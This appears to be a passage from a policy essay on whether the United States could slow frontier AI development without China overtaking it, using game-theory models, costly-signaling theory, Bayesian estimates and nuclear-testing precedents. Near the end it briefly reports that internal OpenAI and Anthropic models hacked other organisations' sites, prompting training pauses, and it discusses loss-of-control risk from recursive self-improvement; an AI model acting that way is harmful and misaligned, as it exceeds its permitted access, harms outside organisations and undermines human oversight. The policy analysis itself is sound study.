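More compute does not speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On that estimate, an American laboratory could run at roughly half speed and still keep pace with a Chinese one. The record since 2023 does not fit this very well, because the American lead should have kept growing if American research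 were almost twice as fast. Instead, the lead has moved between four and 14 months, and most estimates now put it near the average, so Chinese developers must be making up for having fewer chips somehow.

### Whether China would slow without deciding to

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a post on LessWrong, want to know what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide China's AI capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation of American models, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning home, and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers.

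The follower effect works through only some of these channels. Smugglers can deliver just as many chips when American research is slow. But a Chinese developer can't use distillation to copy an ability that no American model has yet. Nor can it steal research methods that Americans haven't developed, or get research help from American models that don't exist yet.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers copy a lot from American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September, in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that American federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also cites Chinese sources. These include an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back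 door" the laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own data pipelines. *America First* uses a rough outside estimate of where Chinese capabilities come from to conclude that coordinated American pacing would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too.

Analysts told Fortune that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap not only by copying but also by using their limited compute more efficiently. Those efficiency gains would survive an American slowdown. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers also building products on Chinese open models. This shows that Chinese developers make things that others want to copy, though not that frontier research in the United States depends on China.

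The follower effect would probably also be delayed. When A slows, B is still 8 months behind and has plenty left to learn from A's existing models. B could copy at its usual rate for a while, running short only as it got closer to A. B's advance of 8 in the example is therefore best read as a total for the year, with faster progress at the start than at the end. Under Parrack's version of pacing, American companies keep deploying their finished models, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them. If the companies kept their best models private, there would be less to copy unless someone stole the weights. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can gain much of it overnight by distillation or theft.

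Nobody has measured how much losing access to the outputs of American models slows Chinese AI progress. Ahmed attributes China's difficulties in late 2026 to a crackdown on distillation, but also to export controls and immature Chinese chips. If Chinese progress slows over the next year, it will be hard to say how much the crackdown contributed.

The follower effect limits premise 1, that China takes the lead if the West slows and China does not, because copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. Stenlund (2026), in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* ("China Has Become Dependent on Copying American AI Models"), reports that experts worry distillation may keep China from reaching the frontier at all, and that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has warned that relying on it could harm China. To overtake a slowed United States, Chinese developers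 would have to keep advancing once there was little left to copy, with perhaps a ninth of the compute.

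## When concern about a danger makes a country willing to hold back

In September 2026, the economics writer Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that people worried about AI need to make China "properly scared", on the assumption that a frightened government is more willing to hold back. Fear often has that effect, but it can also leave a government's choice unchanged or even make it hurry, depending on what the government fears and what it expects its rival to do.

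Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps separate these cases. Suppose countries A and B each choose once between Restrain and Race, without knowing what the other will choose. A country's payoff is a number showing how much it likes an outcome. The tables below use made-up payoffs, with A's listed first.

### Deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

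A government that sees no special danger in AI wants the economic and military benefits, so it would rather both countries race than both hold back. Game theorists call this deadlock.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It would turn down an agreement on mutual restraint even if it were certain that B would comply, because it gets 3 from racing while B holds back and 2 if both hold back.

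Danger can change this, as a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates. Two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In a single round the payoffs form a deadlock: 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe, and 0.6 for being safe alone. But a player who keeps choosing unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

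Suppose A and B come to fear that a race would end badly for both. The value of joint restraint rises from 2 to 4 and the value of a joint race falls from 3 to 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries would now rather restrain together than race together. But if p is the probability that B restrains, A gets an average of 4p by restraining and 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, by racing. The second figure is larger for every possible p, so a country always does better by racing in a single round. Officials in both countries could be sincere about the danger and still race.

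*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the risk of domination by a rival is immediate while the risk from misaligned AI is in the future. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Defence ministries may well think like this. But the formula leaves out the danger from AI itself, which more or less guarantees the conclusion that pausing alone makes a country less secure.

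A government that worries about losing control of its own AI has less to gain from racing alone. If that payoff drops from 5 to 3, the result is an assurance game.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best by matching the other, whether the other holds back or races, as in the middle range of Grace's model. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a classic article on why states that want peace still arm, describes the same situation with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag, yet each will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay.

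Restraining still brings A 4p on average, while racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraining is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, so A's confidence, p, must be above 2/3.

If A fears a joint race even more, so that its payoff from one falls from 2 to 1, racing brings only 2p + 1 and the threshold drops to 1/2. A country might put a low value on a joint race because it fears loss of control or war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

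In general, the threshold is L / (G + L), where G is how much better joint restraint is than racing alone, and L is how much worse restraining alone is than a joint race. In the assurance game above, G is 1 and L is 2.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at almost everything, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt the assumption behind racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But they add that losing control of anything so powerful would be disastrous, that rivals would have a reason to attack before it was finished, and that whoever ran it would gain enormous power at home. Their illustrative payoffs to a country are 10 if both countries restrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. (Their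 table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) G is then 8 (10 minus 2) and L is 1 (1 minus 0), so a country should restrain if it thinks its rival has more than a 1 in 9 chance of doing so.

The difference between 1/9 and 2/3 comes entirely from the choice of numbers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly get an assurance game by raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks. These papers show that fear can make restraint rational, but they don't measure how afraid any government actually is.

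Concern can therefore turn a rival that would never hold back into one that might, but that rival still needs to trust the other side. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for the two governments only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Premise 3, that China would not slow, holds if Beijing is in deadlock, but if Beijing is in an assurance game, the premise's truth depends partly on what Washington does.

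### Fear of the rival

Governments also fear each other, and that fear makes restraint harder. Suppose A decides that restraining alone would leave it at B's mercy, so its payoff for doing so in the assurance game falls from 0 to −2. A's expected payoff from restraining is now 4p − 2(1 − p), so it will restrain only if p is above 4/5.

Jervis thought the strongest driver of the security dilemma was what a state loses by holding back when the other side does not. In a security dilemma, much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast. An American lead in AI is similar. Washington may want it as a margin for safety, while Beijing sees a rival getting ahead in a technology with military uses.

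Officials can also overlook joint restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. It recommended building. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

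A state that can survive its rival's cheating can hold back, watch what the rival does, and respond, without deciding in advance whether to trust it. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States was far enough ahead to wait in this way, and the programme's supporters disagreed. Because the United States leads China in AI by some months and has several times as much compute, it could probably test Chinese intentions at less risk than China could test American ones.

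*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of an AI race in which a lead matters in another way. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest skill minus precautions builds the first powerful AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the higher the chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

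If two teams race without knowing their own or each other's skill, and skill and skimping on precautions matter about equally, the risk of disaster at full enmity is 50%. At half that enmity it is zero, because winning is no longer worth the added danger. With five teams at full enmity, it is 80%. If the two teams at full enmity can see how skilled both of them are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the lead is narrow. Constantly measuring the gap between American and Chinese models may therefore do some harm, although the same information could help each side check that the other is holding back.

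### Why the follower has to be more afraid

The three tables treat A and B alike, but China is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. The key variable, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe victory would be, so the two are equally large when C is 1.

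Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the paper's moderate setting. The formulas then give these results:

| Value of C | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.27 | Races if the follower races | Races |
| About 0.27 to 1.8 | Pauses whatever the follower does | Races |
| About 1.8 to 4.1 | Pauses whatever the follower does | Pauses if the leader does |
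| Above about 4.1 | Pauses whatever the follower does | Pauses whatever the leader does |

The leader gives up little by being careful, since it will probably win anyway, but the follower's best chance of winning comes when the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call the situation in the second row "subversion". Premise 3 is true there even though both governments fear catastrophe equally. With these numbers, China would have to consider a catastrophe nearly seven times as bad as the United States does, relative to the value of winning, before it would join an American pause.

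That is probably too pessimistic about China, because the model assumes that a follower can overtake a leader that pauses. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, as the follower effect implies, they would gain less by continuing to race alone. The model also leaves out repeated choices and treats C as a fact, though the two governments may have quite different beliefs about it. Roussel and colleagues say that fear of losing control is rising, but they rely mostly on open letters, American polls and Western safety institutes, which are weak evidence about opinion in Beijing.

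### When concern works in reverse

A country that is worried about a danger may still leave the precautions to others. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' work without contributing to it.

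China could free-ride on American restraint as well as on American research. If only the most capable models are dangerous, an American slowdown makes China safer too, whether or not China slows. That makes racing alone more attractive. If the payoff for racing alone in the assurance game rises from 3 back to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, so a country can welcome its rival's restraint and also treat it as a reason not to slow down.

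Extreme fear can make a joint race the worst outcome, worse even than restraining alone. If racing alone is still the best outcome, the game becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken. Each side will then back down if it expects the other to keep racing, so each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. A government that is visibly terrified of AI is in a weak position, because its rival can count on it to back down. Both Washington and Beijing might therefore have reason to hide how worried they are.

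Fear can also lead a government to race so that it will be the one in control. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds superintelligence, because the 10% risk is lower than the 20% risk.

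This reasoning depends on a value judgement. If Americans thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as losing control, and expected China to keep control of its system, the two risks would be about equal. A promise from Beijing that credibly cut the 20% to below 10% would also change the answer. Without such a promise, a more frightened government may want the technology for itself. Beijing could reason the same way about American laboratories, and with more cause, since it has good grounds to think they will develop it first.

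### When the choice comes round again

Both countries will choose many times, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side holds back as long as the other does, and races permanently after a breach. With the payoffs above, a country that cheats gets 5 points instead of 4 in the first round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Restraint is then worthwhile if there is at least a 1 in 3 chance, after each round, that another will follow. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. This may not work for AI, because a country that gained a decisive lead by cheating once would have no later round to worry about. The advantage from cheating also depends on how soon the other side notices. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*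 (2025), the first to break an agreement has close to an even chance of winning the race that follows if its rival notices quickly, and perhaps a much better chance if it does not. Verification would help countries notice breaches sooner, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it can give each side more confidence in the other.

### Which game Beijing thinks it is in

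A government that expects AI to be a set of useful tools probably has payoffs close to deadlock. One that expects superintelligence and is sure it could control it has an even stronger reason to race. A government has the payoffs of the assurance game only if it takes superintelligence seriously and also fears losing control of it. Convincing Beijing that superintelligence is near could therefore backfire if Beijing did not also come to fear losing control.

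Chan told a House committee that Chinese leaders mostly want AI as a tool. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping thinks AI will help a huge number of industries, and that China's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", aims to apply it to fields such as manufacturing and science. He said Americans fit every development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), while China's leadership does not. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Beijing's priorities, along with constraints on the industry, have led Chinese developers to compete on goals other than AGI. This looks like deadlock. Joint restraint is worth even less to Beijing because it could mean staying in second place, which Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse to accept permanently.

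The laboratories are more ambitious. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Recursive self-improvement is now an open goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies.

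The laboratories show less fear of what they are trying to build. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie is a partial exception. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. He evidently sees those risks as a reason for care rather than for stopping.

Many Chinese researchers may also picture the danger as slower and milder than their American counterparts do. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world, rather than suddenly through software. People who expect gradual progress also expect to have time to correct mistakes. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI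 but not in superintelligence, although Wu's roadmap is an obvious counterexample.

The warnings of autumn 2026, above all the *Qiushi* essay's sentence about human survival, are the best evidence that some people within the Party system have the fear that an assurance game requires. But Chinese policy has treated AI as a source of growth for years, and the same officials insist that development must continue. On balance, Beijing's behaviour still fits deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma better than an assurance game. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, either country would lose less by holding back alone than its hawks fear, and both could hold back with less trust.

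American officials have to guess which game Beijing is in, and acting on a wrong guess could make it come true. If they assume Beijing is in deadlock, they will put the chance of Chinese restraint near zero and race. If Beijing is actually in an assurance game, Chinese officials who would have held back will see the Americans racing and race too.

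## How much engagement should change the estimate

American officials cannot see Beijing's payoffs, but they can treat what China says and does about AI safety as evidence of them. A Chinese government willing to match Western restraint might write safety rules and host conferences. If a government that would never slow down is almost as likely to do the same, the rules and conferences should barely change officials' estimate of whether China would match restraint.

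### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker is sincere. A government that means to race can give a speech about prudence as easily as one that would gladly slow down. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains the idea with education. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but if studying is easier for productive people, a degree can set them apart, even if they learned nothing useful while earning it.

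*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such signals to other states. They can sink costs by spending up front, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. China could sink costs by leaving some of its best chips idle, or tie its hands by publicly promising to match an American cap on computing power. The promise would probably be a fairly weak constraint, since the Party controls the press that would have to report a breach.

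It is harder for a state to look harmless than to look determined. In Kydd's model, from *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a trustworthy state can reassure another if it is willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than an untrustworthy state would. Kydd used the model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly support the direction of the effects he predicted. In AI, a country in an assurance game might risk a small slowdown of its own to get joint restraint, the outcome it likes best, but a country in deadlock has no such reason to take that risk.

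A government can make a sacrifice without signaling its intentions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a dishonest sender has to lose something by sending the signal, while an honest one may lose nothing. Companies lost popular products under China's AI companion rule, but a government determined to race at the frontier would have had the same reasons to adopt the rule and would have given up just as much. The rule is therefore almost no evidence that China would match Western restraint.

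Yoder also warns that rising states have an incentive to look cooperative while they are weak and their rivals can still punish them, so their good behaviour may not last once they are strong. A Chinese promise to cap training compute would be easy to make today, when Chinese developers are short of chips. The same promise would be much better evidence if Huawei could supply enough chips to fill every data centre in the country.

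Small gestures may not change the estimate much either. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two kinds of cost to Fearon's: instalments, which the sender bears over time, and reducible costs, which it bears at once but can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments, only reducible costs made a low-cost signal more credible than one with no cost. With the other three, credibility rose only when the cost was high. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds to AI. Its examples of instalments include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. Accepting such checks by foreigners would be a strong signal from China, because a government that planned to cheat would risk getting caught.

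Statements that commit the speaker to nothing, which game theorists call cheap talk, can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites the economists Crawford and Sobel's classic result that communication can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) showed in a model of crisis bargaining that even adversaries can change each other's view of their intentions through cheap talk. The United States and China both want to avoid an AI system that nobody controls, so Americans have some reason to believe Chinese officials who describe that danger. But their interests diverge over who leads, so statements about willingness to slow down are harder to believe.

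### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a ratio of 8 means it is strong.

In an illustrative example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China would reciprocate, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the probability of general engagement, meaning speeches, research and guidance, is 0.9 if China would reciprocate and 0.7 if it would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 0.32 to 1, so seeing such engagement raises her estimate from 20% to 24%.

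| What the analyst observes | Probability if China would reciprocate | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engagement | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% |
| No engagement | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 8% |
| A costly act | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |
| No costly act | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 14% |

China's engagement raises her estimate by only 4 points, while its absence would have lowered it by 12. She expected some engagement whatever China's intentions, so seeing it is only weak evidence that China would reciprocate. Silence would have been stronger evidence against, because it would have been unusual and was three times as likely from a China that would not reciprocate as from one that would.

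This also helps explain why Americans disagree about how much Chinese engagement matters. Someone who believed that China ignored AI safety should have put the chance of reciprocity at about 8%. Learning that China does engage should triple that estimate, so the news feels important to him. But his new estimate is only 24%, the same as that of an analyst who already knew about the engagement, and both should still consider reciprocity unlikely.

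The result does not depend much on the exact figures. The estimate would rise to 31% if a China that would not reciprocate had a 0.5 chance of engaging, and to 21% if that chance were 0.85.

The last row of the table needs more caution. No Chinese developer is known to have delayed a frontier model for safety, and on these numbers that would lower the estimate to 14%. But the question is whether China would reciprocate, and so far Beijing has had no concrete offer to respond to. If a China willing to reciprocate had only a 0.1 chance of making a costly first move, the lack of one would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

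### Many statements from one party line

The analyst can correctly multiply the odds again for each new Chinese statement only if the statements are independent, so that each had the same chance of appearing whatever the others had said. If she treated ten statements as independent, each with a ratio of 1.3, her estimate would rise from 20% to about 78%.

Chinese officials follow the line set by one leadership. Once the Party has decided that AI should be "safe and controllable", ministries, diplomats and official newspapers will repeat the phrase, whatever the leadership intends. Each repetition therefore adds little evidence of those intentions, and later ones add almost none.

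The *Qiushi* essay's sentence about human survival departed from the official line, so it deserves more weight than another speech about responsible innovation. Technical papers are also somewhat more independent of that line, since researchers choose many of their own problems. But researchers' worries are evidence about the Chinese government only if the government shares them or listens to the researchers.

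Analysts should discount hostile statements for the same reason. China's foreign ministry called the September appeal for pacing "fearmongering", but it gave up no more by saying so than it would have by praising the appeal. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the reaction partly to fierce opposition to American containment. He doubts the reaction is permanent and thinks China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

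### Other reasons for China to engage

In the example, China has a 0.7 probability of engaging even if it would not reciprocate restraint. The probability is high because China has several reasons to engage that are unrelated to slowing down. Yoder identifies this kind of ambiguity about motives as a general obstacle to reassurance. A state that wants to look friendly will encourage others to attribute its cooperative acts to the motive they care about most.

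The Party wants to keep control at home. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of short comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, Kevin Allison argues that Beijing and Washington define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party. Many of China's chatbot rules fit this explanation well.

China also wants influence over technical standards and status among developing countries. The new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai serves both purposes. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, China claims to speak for the global community, and its action plan for AI governance presents other countries' choice as taking part or being obstructionist. China benefits from presenting the choice this way even if nothing comes of the plan, and perhaps benefits most when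 Washington refuses to take part.

Engagement also lets China put pressure on American export controls by presenting them as an obstacle to safety, as it does in its governance framework.

Chinese leaders may also be afraid of losing control of AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* judges them more concerned than American politicians, and open to the idea that sharing what they have learned may be in China's interest. Emily Otto, who contributed to the same comments as Allison, sees the control problem as common ground. She expects that either country would try frantically to stop recursive self-improvement once instructions had gone catastrophically wrong, but such an emergency stop would not be reciprocity.

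Each motive would lead China to respond differently to an offer of mutual pacing:

| Motive for engagement | Likely response to an offer |
|---|---|
| Control at home | Little interest in limits on training, and resistance to foreign inspectors |
| Influence over standards | A counterproposal to negotiate in a body that China hosts |
| Standing with developing countries | A warm public welcome, but less interest in a private offer or in binding terms |
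| Pressure against export controls | Willingness to bargain, with access to chips as the price |
| Fear of losing control | Detailed questions about limits and checks, and readiness to accept real costs |

Fear is the motive most likely to produce reciprocity, but a government that mainly wanted chips might also slow down if it were offered enough in return. Different parts of the Chinese state probably have different motives, and an offer would force them to decide which mattered most.

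Even a government that fears AI might refuse an agreement on restraint because it distrusts the other side. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place, and some Chinese commentators suspect that sharing safety data is a ruse to take their country's technology. A refusal would therefore lower the estimate, but less than it would if distrust played no part.

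In the same article, American diplomats complain that China manipulates dialogue for political gain. They cite its decision to end climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The episode suggests that Beijing will break off talks on a shared danger over an unrelated dispute, though it is poor evidence that China did not care about the climate. Unrelated disputes would pose the same risk to an agreement on AI.

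### The best case for taking engagement seriously

The calculation above treats engagement only as evidence of whether China would match Western restraint, but engagement can also affect how likely that is. An agreement on frontier AI would need Chinese specialists who could test a model for dangerous abilities, estimate the compute used to train it and explain to the leadership why this mattered. China had few such people a decade ago. Its laboratories and standards committees are now training more of them, and some have met their Western counterparts often enough to know whom to call. Even if China developed this expertise and these contacts for prestige, they would make a deal easier to reach.

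Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, identifies two main ways institutions might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. The organisation in Shanghai is a weak signal, because a government seeking only influence would also have founded it. It could become a commitment if its members adopted rules that would be embarrassing to break.

A government that distrusts its rival can adopt domestic rules with little risk that the rival will exploit them, which makes them a safer way to begin than promises abroad. Domestic rules are also evidence of how the government would act abroad if the same preferences lie behind both. The companion rule doesn't meet that condition. China's new requirement for ethics review could meet it if a committee stopped a major training run because the model might escape control, since a government intent on winning a race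 would be tempted to overrule the committee.

*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, even though friendly words are easy to say. A hostile state would have to hide its real policy to do the same, which can be burdensome. This is a fair reason to give sustained Chinese engagement more weight than a single speech. But a closed political system can keep secrets easily, and China would have little to hide here. Its officials say openly that development must go on, so racing while writing safety guidance would not contradict them.

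Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both agreed that it would be devastating, and suggests that frontier AI safety is the modern equivalent. If so, engagement would be most valuable for building a shared understanding of what could go wrong. Reciprocity probably requires that understanding, but the American and Chinese governments could have it and still each wait for the other to act first.

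If China did make a real sacrifice to signal restraint, it might not persuade the Americans who most needed persuading. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments with the American public on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so signals that required sacrifice drove opinion further apart. Officials with access to intelligence may behave differently, but they answer to that public.

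### The same test applied to the United States

An analyst in Beijing who asked whether the United States would match Chinese restraint would find plenty of engagement. The US government has a body that tests advanced models, and the largest American developers publish safety frameworks. On 29 September 2026 the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

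For each example of American engagement with AI safety, she should ask whether an America that would never slow down would have done the same. Such an America could still test its models, since testing one does not delay the next, and its companies may sign voluntary commitments to avoid compulsory ones. The general case that America would reciprocate restraint is therefore about as weak as the case that China would. If she began at 20%, these examples would give her little reason to go much above 24%.

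Some American companies and their employees have made statements about slowing AI development, which most Chinese statements do not address. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Anthropic as saying that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a call for the tools to pace automated AI development. But the signatories cannot bind their government, and Leicht observes that President Trump has shown no interest, that Congress seems unlikely to act in time and that some frontier companies do not support the idea.

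American official statements often sound less cooperative than Chinese ones. *MAD problem*, an article on AI relations between the two countries, quotes the treasury secretary as telling The Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." The Union of Concerned Scientists says Trump's AI Action Plan criticises attempts at international governance as "anti-American" obstructions. An analyst who relied only on official statements would probably rate China as more willing to cooperate. But the American statements don't commit the government to anything either, and a government hoping for a good bargain might sound just as stubborn.

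The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after disclosing in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. The pauses are some evidence of American restraint, because they delayed both companies in a close contest, and no Chinese frontier developer has publicly done the same. But both companies were responding to their own accidents, and a company worried about lawsuits and its reputation might have paused too, even if it would never slow down for China's sake.

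American promises have weaknesses too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but its reasoning also applies to a promise to slow down. First, AI itself could shift the balance of power, so a penalty that deters Washington today might look trivial if it later expected a decisive advantage from breaking its word. Second, intentions change when new people take office or leaders change their minds. Tying hands, in Fearon's sense, may not help, because it is unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it.

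Patell and Guest also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. If officials in Beijing think the same way, one American company that refused to slow down could undo the reassurance offered by all the others. China's government has an advantage here because it can order its companies to comply and its leader does not face an election, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had given the order.

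## How earlier acts of restraint were answered

When governments have held back from dangerous technologies, their rivals have responded in different ways. One matched the restraint within eight days, another did so after almost four years, and a third signed a treaty but secretly did the opposite.

### China and the nuclear test moratoria

The halt to nuclear testing in the early 1990s is probably the closest precedent for pacing AI, because the leading powers stopped and China, which was behind, had to decide whether to join them. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began it with a moratorium in October 1991. According to Kimball (2010), this prompted American legislators to start their own. The United States last tested on 23 September 1992. Britain had to stop too, because it tested its weapons in Nevada, and Russia and France kept moratoria. The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't Resume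 A-Tests* explains that these halts all depended on no other country testing, and that China never agreed to them.

China continued testing nuclear weapons during a moratorium it had not joined. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993) told Bill Clinton on 17 September that China was preparing a test for 5 October. More than 20 countries asked Beijing to call it off, but China carried out the test on that date. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), the White House urged China to join the moratorium and ordered preparations for possible American tests the following year. *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2003), a chronology for Congress, lists six more Chinese tests, the last on 29 July 1996.

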